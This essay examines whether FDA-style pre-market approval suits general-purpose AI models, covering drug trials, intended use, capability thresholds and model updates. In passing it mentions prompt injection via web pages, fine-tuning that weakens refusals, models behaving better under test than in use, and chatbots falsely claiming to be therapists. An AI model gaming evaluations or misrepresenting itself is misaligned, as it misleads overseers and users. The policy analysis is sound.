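# Why FDA-style approval may not fit general-purpose AI models

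## Tutt's proposal and the drug-approval system it copies

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined trial results and approved the drug for a stated use. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a US government lawyer, proposed the same kind of approval before sale for software that learns from data. Lawyers, researchers and politicians have raised the idea repeatedly since then. Critics answer that drug approval suits products with a stated purpose and a fixed composition, and that general-purpose AI models have neither. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms build their own products on them.

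The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, has collected quotations from both sides of the debate. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, while the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called this kind of approach a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Much of the disagreement depends on details of how drug approval works.

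### How a new drug gets approved

Researchers first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals. These studies are usually small, but they must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity before researchers decide whether to try the drug on people, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida training page.

To get permission to test a drug on people, the developer sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application with the animal data, manufacturing information, a plan for each proposed study and the results of any earlier research in humans. A team that includes a physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist then has 30 days to review it. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the investigators aren't qualified to run it. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends comments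 meant to improve the trial.

The trials themselves come in phases. The figures below are from the FDA's *Step 3*, part of its guide for patients.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much of the drug the body tolerates, and its acute side effects | About 70% |
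| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how to design Phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population, and its rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the last column through, about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3.

The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which are studies designed to distinguish the drug's effect from a placebo effect, biased observation or a disease that was getting better anyway. The FDA usually interpreted this as requiring two such trials. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the default would be one trial plus confirmatory evidence, an option the law has allowed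 since 1997. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Some of their predecessors disliked how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). The FDA issued draft guidance in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), lists what may count as confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or trials of approved drugs in the same class. Whether the FDA requires one trial or two, researchers still test a narrow question, which is whether the drug improves an outcome chosen in advance in people with a particular condition.

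The company then files a New Drug Application, which must include everything from the animal studies to Phase 3, along with a proposed label. If the application is complete, reviewers have 6 to 10 months to evaluate it, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* says the review focuses on whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug consistently. If the drug meets all three requirements, the agency and the company settle the final wording of the label, which tells doctors what the drug treats, how to use it and what the risks are.

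After approving a drug, the FDA can require further studies (Phase 4), collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. This oversight is weaker than the review before sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies (31%), probably in part because they had less incentive to do them once they had approval.

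### Intended use and off-label use

The FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective for its intended use, meaning the purpose for which the maker offers it, rather than in general. "Safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for that use, so the FDA can't judge safety until the use is specified.

The FDA defines a product's intended use, in a rule it revised in the Federal Register (2021), as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Labels and advertisements are evidence of that intent, but so are the product's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it, so a firm cannot escape regulation by leaving an obvious purpose unstated. One commenter on the draft rule wanted only promotional claims to count. The FDA refused, citing four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that Congress wrote "intended" in the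 statute and not "claimed".

Two further provisions in the rule matter for the AI debate. A firm does not intend another use of its approved drug merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the drug for that use. If a distributor sells a product for a different purpose from the one the manufacturer intended, the distributor must supply labelling for the new purpose.

Off-label use is use of an approved product for a purpose, patient group or dose that its approval does not cover. Examples in the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* include a doctor who gives a chemotherapy drug for a type of cancer not on the label, and a patient who takes two tablets a day when the approved dose is one. Once a drug is approved for one use, doctors may generally prescribe it for another if they judge it medically appropriate for the patient, even though the FDA has not determined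 that it is safe and effective for that use. Drug approval therefore controls what a company may offer, but leaves much of how the drug is used to licensed professionals.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell use the term *approval regulation* for a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking some next step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results for powerful models but did not make any permission depend on them.

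The combination changes how firms behave. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would have required of itself, so the firm tests more. Most of the system's cost comes from this testing, and little from the agency's decision. A drug company also earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it will soon apply again and has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

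All this needs a lot of scaffolding, which in medicine is easy to overlook because it is already there. Carpenter and Ezell list the following conditions:

- The regulator can identify the product. For drugs this is the molecule, and since every patient took the same molecule, the regulator can add up the experiences of thousands of them.
- It can identify the firms. Drug development is expensive and depends on patents, so the companies that do it are well known.
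- It can measure the risks. Liver damage is a good example: researchers know to look for it, have established ways to measure it, and run trials large enough to estimate how often it happens.
- It can see that testing is taking place. Every drug under study in people must have Investigational New Drug status, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians see the trials too.
- It can see development and sale. Insurers pay for listed drugs from licensed providers, which leaves little room for a secret one, although supplements and home-grown cannabis do exist at the margins.
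- The industry and the professions around it make the other conditions easier to meet. The firms are few enough to watch, and doctors enforce standards of their own.

The law itself partly creates several of these conditions. Trials are visible, for example, because the law requires companies to register them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet the conditions yet, but they do not treat this as permanent. They note that drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form.

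### Tutt's agency

Tutt was writing just after Google's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. He was concerned about algorithms that programmers train on data instead of writing out step by step, because even their makers often cannot predict or explain what they do. When IBM's Watson, playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, its engineers had several explanations and did not know which was right. The cause of a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot was also unclear. The sensors might have missed the truck in the car's path, or the software might have mistaken it for an overpass.

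For Tutt the nearest relative of such a system is a drug. Drug companies, too, often begin with little more than a smart guess about how a compound works, and the body is so complicated that they cannot foresee all its effects. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered what else the drug did. The hair-loss treatment Rogaine began as a medicine for high blood pressure. (Tutt tells these stories to show how unpredictable drugs are. They also show that one compound can have more than one use, which the FDA handles by judging each intended use on its own evidence.)

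Why not let the courts deal with the harm afterwards? Tutt concedes that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, coped with the arrival of the car. He thought that it and the criminal law would do worse with learning algorithms, for three reasons:

- Fault is hard to measure. Courts have a workable idea of what it means for a person to be negligent, and no such idea for a trading program that makes a bad bet or a self-driving car that causes one collision to avoid a worse one.
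- Harm is hard to trace. If a hiring algorithm rejects too many women, the cause might be a programmer's typo, or prejudice already present in the training data, or plain chance.
- Human responsibility is hard to assign. One company may write the code, another sell the training data, and a third modify the result for a purpose the first never imagined.

He added that lawsuits are slow, and that an algorithm might do small harms over a long period or a very large harm very rarely. Either pattern gives courts and markets little evidence to act on in time. These are decent arguments for acting before sale, but the point about responsibility also weakens the case for his remedy. If customers can copy and alter an algorithm, an agency that approved the original would have much the same trouble as a court in deciding who is responsible.

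The agency he wanted would have begun by sorting algorithms, so that it could ignore most of them. He offered this as a possible scale:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Entirely deterministic: a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey Box | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black Box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, and so has reached or exceeded human intelligence |
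| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively |

The scale's labels are imprecise. A Turing test shows whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, not whether it is sentient. More important for the later debate, the scale sorts algorithms by how they work and how intelligent they are, regardless of their use. A Type 2 system might recommend films or steer an ambulance, and Tutt himself says that a bad film recommendation is no cause for concern, so the agency would still have to ask what each algorithm was for.

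Tutt gave the agency three kinds of power. As a standards-setting body, it would classify algorithms, write performance and design standards, and propose how to divide liability among coders, sellers and users. As a "soft-touch" regulator, it would require disclosure, ranging from having an outside organisation certify the code in confidence to making a company publish technical details it would rather keep as trade secrets. Its "hard-edged" power was to require approval before sale, which Tutt reserved for complex algorithms in important jobs. The maker would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that satisfactory measures were in place against harmful misuse.

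Under Tutt's proposal, the agency could attach conditions to its approval, such as allowing a cruise-control algorithm only on highways. Off-label use, or marketing an unapproved algorithm, could then bring legal sanctions. Tutt mentions these sanctions in only one sentence and does not say whether the maker or the user would face them. His rule on off-label use is stricter than the FDA's, which generally leaves off-label prescribing to the doctor's judgement. The stricter rule may make sense because a driver can switch on highway cruise control in a city street without anyone like a doctor reviewing the decision.

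### The argument from disasters

Tutt expected people to object that it was too early to regulate algorithms, that algorithms did not need regulation, or that regulation does more harm than good. He answered each objection briefly, then pointed to the FDA's history, arguing that the agency had met the same resistance at every stage and outlasted it.

The federal law of 1906 regulated purity and labelling, but companies could still sell most drugs without showing that they were safe. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial, in sweet-tasting diethylene glycol so that children would take it. Diethylene glycol is a poison used as antifreeze. The company had run no toxicity tests, and when people began to die it tried to recall the medicine without telling anyone why. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next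 year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to submit proof of safety before selling a new drug.

Thalidomide exposed gaps in the 1938 law. In 1960, an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on the market abroad, without evidence from controlled trials. The FDA held up the application for about a year because the company's claims did not match even the crude animal data, and in that time doctors learned that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children around the world were born with disabilities. Some were born in the United States, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs freely as long as they called it an experiment, and this company had distributed tens of thousands of doses. Congress responded with strict rules for trials, and the 1962 amendment added proof of efficacy to the existing requirement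 to prove safety, as the AI Now Institute notes in its history of the agency.

Tutt concludes that algorithms will follow the same path, with a disaster leading to a regulator, and that it would be better to create the regulator before the disaster. This is plausible as a political forecast, but it helps less in judging whether the regulator would know what to test for. Even if a scandal pushes Congress to demand proof of safety, someone still has to work out what would count as proof. In 1937 the FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous, so a basic toxicity test would have caught the problem. Carpenter and Ezell, telling the same history, give much of the credit for modern drug review to advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trial design.

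### Single-task standards and a general agency

Tutt sketched three sample standards that makers might have to meet. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. These figures are based on American roads in 2012, and checking them takes an enormous amount of driving. An algorithm that screens job applicants could not under-represent any legally protected group by more than 20%, a margin he borrowed from federal guidelines on hiring. The maker of a stock-trading algorithm would have to predict how much its returns would swing and report this to investors, which is closer to a disclosure rule than a safety standard. In each case the software does one known job, so the regulator knows which outcome to measure.

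When Tutt explains why a single agency should do all of this, he assumes the opposite. He writes that the same algorithm could one day "drive a car and fly an airplane", and that Watson could give expert advice in anything from medicine to finance. If the road-safety regulator handled cars and the aviation regulator handled drones, one algorithm might face two different sets of rules. But his own standards imply that it should, because deaths per 100 million road miles don't measure how safely an algorithm flies a plane, and neither that figure nor an aviation figure could be used to judge its investment advice.

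This is more a tension than a contradiction, because one agency can apply many standards, as the FDA does when it approves the same drug for two diseases on separate evidence. Tutt also favoured centralising because experts are scarce, lessons from one field might help in the next, and divided regulators tend to leave problems to each other. He accepted that existing agencies might keep the main responsibility for their own technologies. The algorithm that drives and flies could go through two approvals at the same agency. That works as long as the maker can name the uses in advance and there are few enough to test one at a time. Tutt gives no sample standard for an algorithm whose uses the maker cannot name in advance.

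## Open-ended use and the missing intended use

Critics of FDA-style approval start from the kind of product for which Tutt gave no standard. Their argument goes like this:

1. A regulator approves a product by weighing its benefits against its risks for a stated use.
2. A general-purpose model has no stated use. People ask the same model to write code, explain a rash and draft a letter to the landlord.
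3. A trial of the model therefore has no agreed outcome to measure, and no defined population to measure it in.
4. Without such a trial, the regulator has nothing to weigh.

The third step is easiest to see in a trial of a device with a stated use. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a background paper for a committee of outside advisers, a device also has indications for use, which are the conditions it treats and the patients who have them. Suppose a company makes an app for insomnia. From the indication, the company knows whom to enrol, what to measure (sleep) and roughly how long the trial should last. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the company would typically also need a sham app that matches the real one except for the therapy, and to design it the company would have to know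 which part of the app was the therapy.

The FDA wants to know whether the maker of a chatbot therapist claims it treats one condition or several. Either way, the chatbot has a far narrower use than a model that also writes code.

### What a trial would count

Tutt's standard for self-driving cars was fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. If a car has no fatal accidents during testing, how far does it have to drive to meet the standard?

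If fatal accidents happen at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is $e^{-rn}$. The test has to be long enough that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n=\frac{3.0}{r}=\frac{3.0}{1.13}\times 100\text{ million}\approx 265\text{ million miles}$$

A thousand test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need a little over five years to cover the required distance. A single fatal accident during testing would raise that distance to about 420 million miles. Tutt's limit on injuries, 80 per 100 million miles, takes far less driving to check because it allows a higher rate. Just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

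This is slow and expensive, but everyone knows what to count. The event is a fatal accident and the denominator is miles driven.

For a model that writes code, gives medical advice and drafts letters, the event counted might be a security hole, a wrong dose or a wrong date in a letter. These differ so much in seriousness that people would have to agree on a scale before adding them up. The denominator of the rate might be the number of questions, conversations or users.

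Even if the regulator settled all that, the result would depend on what people asked. To use invented numbers, suppose the model makes a harmful error in 1 of every 100 medical answers and 1 of every 10,000 other answers. If 1% of questions are medical, it makes about 2 harmful errors per 10,000 answers overall. If 20% are medical, the same model makes about 21. Its maker may not know before release which mix of questions to expect. Driving has a milder version of this problem, since some roads are more dangerous than others, but a regulator can specify the mix of roads.

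The regulator could instead require a separate rate for each use, much as the FDA does with drugs. That would work for medical advice, and perhaps for code. But the list of uses is open-ended, and makers learn of many uses only when customers discover them.

### Harms nobody has listed

The driving calculation also assumes that testers know which harm to look for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators know in practice where most of a drug's risk lies, although an infinite number of things could in theory go wrong. Researchers can estimate how often liver damage leads to a transplant or death, and oncology has a subfield that studies what cancer drugs do to the heart.

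Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance about AI. In Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. They think it is unknown whether regulators can assign usable probabilities to the risks of AI. In the other kind, which they call deep ambiguity, some harms are missing from the list because nobody has imagined them. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is biased towards scenarios they have already thought of. Similarly, banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but nobody tested for a severe enough fall in house prices.

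On its own, this argument is weaker than the one about intended use. Drugs have also caused harms that nobody was looking for, as thalidomide did, and the list of known drug harms is long partly because researchers have been adding to it for a century. Researchers could build a similar list for AI, but it would be harder to complete. A drug does its direct damage in the body, which has a limited number of organs, while a model can do damage in any activity people use it for, and the range of those activities is open-ended.

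### The comparison with off-label use

People also find new uses for drugs, as they did for Viagra and Rogaine, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label. If the FDA can approve a drug for one disease and tolerate its use for others, perhaps an AI agency could approve a model for drafting letters and tolerate its other uses.

Evidence about a drug carries over between uses better than evidence about a model does. If a drug damages the livers of arthritis patients, a doctor considering it for another disease knows it may harm those patients' livers too. But knowing that a model makes few errors when writing letters tells us very little about the quality of its advice on insulin.

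The larger problem is that anyone can ask a chatbot about insulin without a professional's agreement, whereas a licensed doctor stands between a drug and the patient. Carpenter and Ezell note that professional standards for prescribers, backed by the threat of lawsuits, govern what happens to a drug after approval, and that the equivalents for AI are at an early stage.

A chatbot open to the public is closer to a medical product sold without a prescription than to one used off-label. Most digital mental health devices that the FDA has authorised require a prescription. To sell such a device over the counter, the maker must show that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber. A maker switching an existing device from prescription to over-the-counter sale would probably have to file a new application. The medical comparison therefore implies more testing for a public chatbot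 than the off-label argument suggests.

The argument is stronger where a professional uses the software. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. Such software may fall outside FDA regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables decision support tools*.

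### Approving applications instead

An application usually has an intended use, which the underlying model lacks. If a company sells a tool that drafts medical notes, a regulator can compare the notes with what the doctor and patient said. For this reason, the AI Now Institute concluded in 2024 that the FDA approach is most workable for applications and perhaps intractable for base models. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called for two checkpoints, one for the model and another for high-risk applications.

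One reason to require approval for the model itself is that its developer has information that an application's maker does not. Carpenter and Ezell observe that firms deploying a model often have less money and expertise than its developer, and no access to proprietary details. A small medical software company can measure how well its own product performs, but it can't inspect the model's training data for bias. Another reason is that many products may use the same model. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) gives the example of a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report, both built on the same foundation model. A flaw in that model could affect both products, and reviewers assessing each product separately might miss the common cause.

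These are good reasons to want an approval requirement for the model itself, but without an intended use, examiners still wouldn't know what to test.

Approving applications is also an incomplete answer, because an application can stray outside its intended use. The FDA describes an app that tells people whether studies have found an interaction between a herb and a drug. Without good controls, a version built on a generative model might recommend a different combination as a treatment. A tool that summarises a consultation might add a diagnosis the doctor never made. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Aldo Badano, who led an FDA software division, told the agency's 2024 advisory meeting that intended use is hard to define when inputs and outputs are open-ended. For these products, the regulator has to test both whether the software stays within its purpose and how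 well it serves that purpose.

Some developers also sell the public direct access to a general chatbot. An agency that reviewed only specialised products would never examine it.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Approval of the model itself could depend on capability thresholds. These are levels of a named dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks or with making a biological weapon, at which stricter rules apply. The regulator tests the ability directly, so it doesn't need to know what customers will do with the model. The trial's outcome can be the number of tasks the model completes, or the difference in results between people who have its help and people who don't.

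If the regulator can also block the release of a model that crosses the threshold, this is what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, which combines testing with a veto. It deals with deliberate misuse, including uses the maker forbids, which an intended-use rule handles badly, but it misses ordinary mistakes. For example, a model that can't help someone build a bomb can still give a diabetic the wrong dose. The problem of unimagined harms also remains, because someone has to name an ability before anyone can test for it.

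A pass may also be misleading. Carpenter and Ezell warn that test material can leak into a model's training data, and that training might lead advanced models to behave better in tests than in actual use. They suggest combining behavioural tests with other methods, such as studying the model's internal workings or trying it in realistic but contained environments.

Capability testing also leaves out proof of benefit. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs whose toxicity would be unacceptable in a headache pill, because the benefit to cancer patients outweighs it. A capability threshold involves no such comparison, so a model that exceeded it would face restrictions even if it were very useful, and a useless model would pass if it stayed below. American drug law had much the same gap before Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962.

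The case for making a company prove that its model works depends on the use. It is weak for writing letters, because customers can judge the quality of a letter themselves. But they usually can't tell whether a medical answer is right, which is much the same reason for making drug companies prove that their drugs work. A capability threshold is therefore a poor substitute for a trial when a model gives medical advice.

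### How the FDA treats chatbots that answer medical questions

The FDA already has to decide which AI products it regulates, and it does so by intended use. The law defines a medical device partly as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In its discussion paper of August 2026, the agency wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", a line quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices through the FDA.)

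The examples below come from the agency's 2024 and 2025 papers for its advisers.

| Product | FDA position |
|---|---|
| Foundation model designed for a wide range of tasks | Generally not a device |
| Educational tool for training health professionals | Probably not a device |
| App that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules because the risk is low |
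| Software that analyses a patient's data and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation | A device that the FDA regulates |

A general chatbot can do what the last row describes. The FDA regulates software sold to advise patients on their insulin doses, but at present it does not regulate a general chatbot that gives a patient the same advice in the same words. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the agency's purview.

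Makary, then the FDA commissioner, explained this attitude on television in January. MeriTalk reported that he said "we're not going to outrun that lion" about software that only provides information, such as ChatGPT or Google. He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns but would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result.

The same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare. Users can connect their medical records to either, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. OpenAI says its product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

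Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this disclaimer doesn't settle a chatbot's intended use. The FDA may look beyond a company's marketing to the product's design and to what the company knows about how customers use it. Martin and Peile reason that a health chatbot without guardrails against requests for a diagnosis is designed for diagnosis.

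The point about design is strong, and it fits the FDA's 2021 rule on intended use. The rule protects firms that merely know about off-label use, but only for approved products, and ChatGPT Health isn't one. Martin and Peile also say the FDA should be obliged to act. That is harder to establish, since the agency already chooses not to enforce its rules against many products that may be devices. But it justifies that choice by their low risk, and a chatbot that people consult instead of a doctor may not be low-risk.

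The current line also gives companies a reason to stay vague about medical purposes. A firm that wants to sell a chatbot for treating depression should expect to run a controlled trial, but a general chatbot can have the same conversation without one. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. At the FDA's 2025 advisory meeting, William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on devices, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

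The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives no further guidance on which functions count as devices, according to Covington's law firm alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For products that do count, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device and not just the foundation model. The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which a developer could describe its model to the agency, and which device makers could cite with permission. This might narrow the information gap between developers and device makers, but it would not authorise the model for any use. The agency asks what would persuade developers to take part when they have little incentive to disclose anything.

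The FDA describes a possible way to test these devices, inspired by the training and evaluation of physicians. Examiners don't test a doctor on every case the doctor might meet, and the agency reasons that no one can test an open-ended device that way either. Makers would first run the device through benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance with real patient records or with actors playing patients. Innolitics lists ten abilities that the benchmarks might cover, including recognising an emergency, calculating a dose from a patient's weight and staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to push it outside.

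The evidence required would depend on how far the device directs or takes action, and on how bad a wrong answer would be. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would need less evidence than advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with a panel of clinicians, or with a typical clinician in practice.

This answers the third step of the critics' argument, because a trial doesn't need a single outcome if examiners can sample enough of the skills that a job requires. But there has to be a job to test for. Medicine has guidelines, exams and experienced practitioners who can say what a competent answer looks like, but no profession covers everything a general-purpose model does. Even in medicine, the details are unsettled. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA never explains how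 makers should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary, and thinks this question should arguably have come first.

The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices authorised so far uses generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that uses a language model. The two sources may define generative AI differently, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. If that description is right, UpDoc obtained clearance by limiting the model to a narrow task under a clinician's supervision.

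The discussion paper is not guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it. Patients, clinicians and companies sent in hundreds of comments, and the agency plans to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

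## Models that change after approval

If researchers test a drug on 3,000 people, a doctor can apply the results to the next patient because that patient takes the same drug. The critics' second premise is that general-purpose models change after approval, so a regulator who approves one in January may know little about what people are using by the summer.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which changes only when someone changes it. Medical Device Developments, a trade publication, quotes Dennis, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, as saying that change is "built in" to AI because it learns from the data people put into it. Some systems do work that way, but with most chatbots the developer releases a version and later replaces it. A law could therefore regulate decisions to change a model, but there are a great many of them, and the developer makes only some.

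### The regulated unit

Carpenter and Ezell ask what an approval would cover (the regulated unit). Drug law has categories such as the "New Molecular Entity" to mark where one product ends and another begins.

The line between one AI model and another is much harder to draw. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can give a finished model new abilities or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task, can change the risks without changing the model's parameters. Any firm between the developer and the user could fine-tune a model or add scaffolding. Conversely, a new model might not need to count as new if its design and training data are much the same as an old one's. Researchers are working on models that resist harmful modification, but Carpenter and Ezell leave open how much this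 will help.

### One model from January to October

Suppose a regulator approves a general-purpose model in January, having tested it as a plain chatbot. Five changes follow.

| Month | Change | What it might do to the risks | New approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Safety patch: the developer trains the model to resist a newly discovered trick for getting weapons advice | Closes one hole, but the model may start refusing harmless chemistry questions | No, but the developer should report the patch and rerun the January tests |
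| April | New system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) | The model might stop suggesting that people see a doctor | Only if it gives the model a new purpose or removes a safeguard the regulator relied on |
| June | Web access | The model can act on websites, and may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a page | Yes, because nobody tested this in January |
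| August | A customer fine-tunes the model on its own records | The model may do the customer's work better and refuse dangerous requests less often | Depends on the result, which someone has to test |
| October | Retrained successor | New abilities, and possibly new faults | Yes, though the developer could reuse some of the old evidence |

These answers are debatable, and a regulator would want a simpler rule. It might require a new approval only when the developer trains a new model. The regulator would then not review the first four changes, and by August the customer's staff could be using a model with web access and weakened refusals, approved on the basis of tests of a chatbot that had neither. The developer would also have a reason to call the October model an update, since nobody has settled how much retraining makes a model new.

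A strict rule might instead require approval for any change to the parameters, instructions or tools. If the regulator then takes 30 days to review the patch for the hole discovered in February, anyone who knows the trick can use it for another month. The developer might also save up its patches and submit them together to avoid repeated applications. If 1,000 customers each fine-tune one approved model twice a year, the regulator would receive 2,000 applications a year.

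A compromise that required approval only for changes that matter would be hard to apply, because often the only way to tell whether a change matters is to run the tests again. The size of the change is a poor guide, since one line in a system prompt may affect medical answers more than a month of retraining does.

### Pooling the evidence

How a regulator defines the regulated unit also determines which evidence it can combine. Some customers using the January model would stay on the unpatched version, write their own system prompts, switch off web access or do no fine-tuning. Those four yes-or-no choices make $2^4=16$ possible versions, even before the successor comes out.

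Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that the model makes a harmful error in fewer than 1 of every 10,000 answers. Examiners would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no harmful errors, by the same calculation as for self-driving cars. Those 30,000 answers would cover all 16 versions if the versions are similar enough to pool, but otherwise examiners would have to check 30,000 for each version, or 480,000 in total.

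Incident reports have the same problem. A dozen reports of wrong doses might come from a flaw in every version or only in those with web access, and a regulator can't tell which unless the reports identify the version. *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), a UK advisory body, addresses part of this problem. According to *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026), the commission wants the UK regulator to be able to identify AI devices after deployment, with version control. That would let the regulator sort reports by version, but the regulator would still have to judge which versions are similar enough to count together.

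### The speed objection

In September 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, told a G20 session that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster. He said that new medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He predicted that models would get "stuck in a long queue", as at the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026).

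His estimate of the pace was about right, though some companies have moved faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 dates from September 2026, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

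The comparison with drugs is looser because most of the years spent developing a drug go into clinical trials, which have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack doesn't involve that wait. But the FDA also takes 6 to 10 months to review a finished application. A developer releasing a model every two months would release three to five more before it got an answer on the first. An AI agency would therefore have to be much faster than the FDA even if testing took no time. This may be possible, since the US government's voluntary reviews give it access to a model up to 30 days before release.

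Some tests can't be hurried, however. In a six-month trial of whether a chatbot helps people with depression, the version being tested would probably be replaced before the trial ended. For outcomes like this, Sacks's objection is hard to answer unless the regulator accepts evidence from an earlier version, which requires knowing how similar the versions are. The length of his queue also depends on that similarity, since Google's four models might need four full reviews, or one full review and three short ones.

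Sacks also argued that the young founders of Meta and Google could not have navigated an approval process in Washington. That argument is less persuasive for developers of the largest models, which each cost over a hundred million dollars to train, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving them. It is more persuasive for a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model, if the rules treat the result as a new product.

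He proposed instead to rely on existing laws, such as those on fraud and defective products, perhaps with added disclosure and audits, and to regulate products once they had succeeded and people understood their effects. This works for harms that build up slowly and can be undone. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning from experience, but they warn that the most severe harms may leave conditions that are hard to escape.

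### Approving changes in advance

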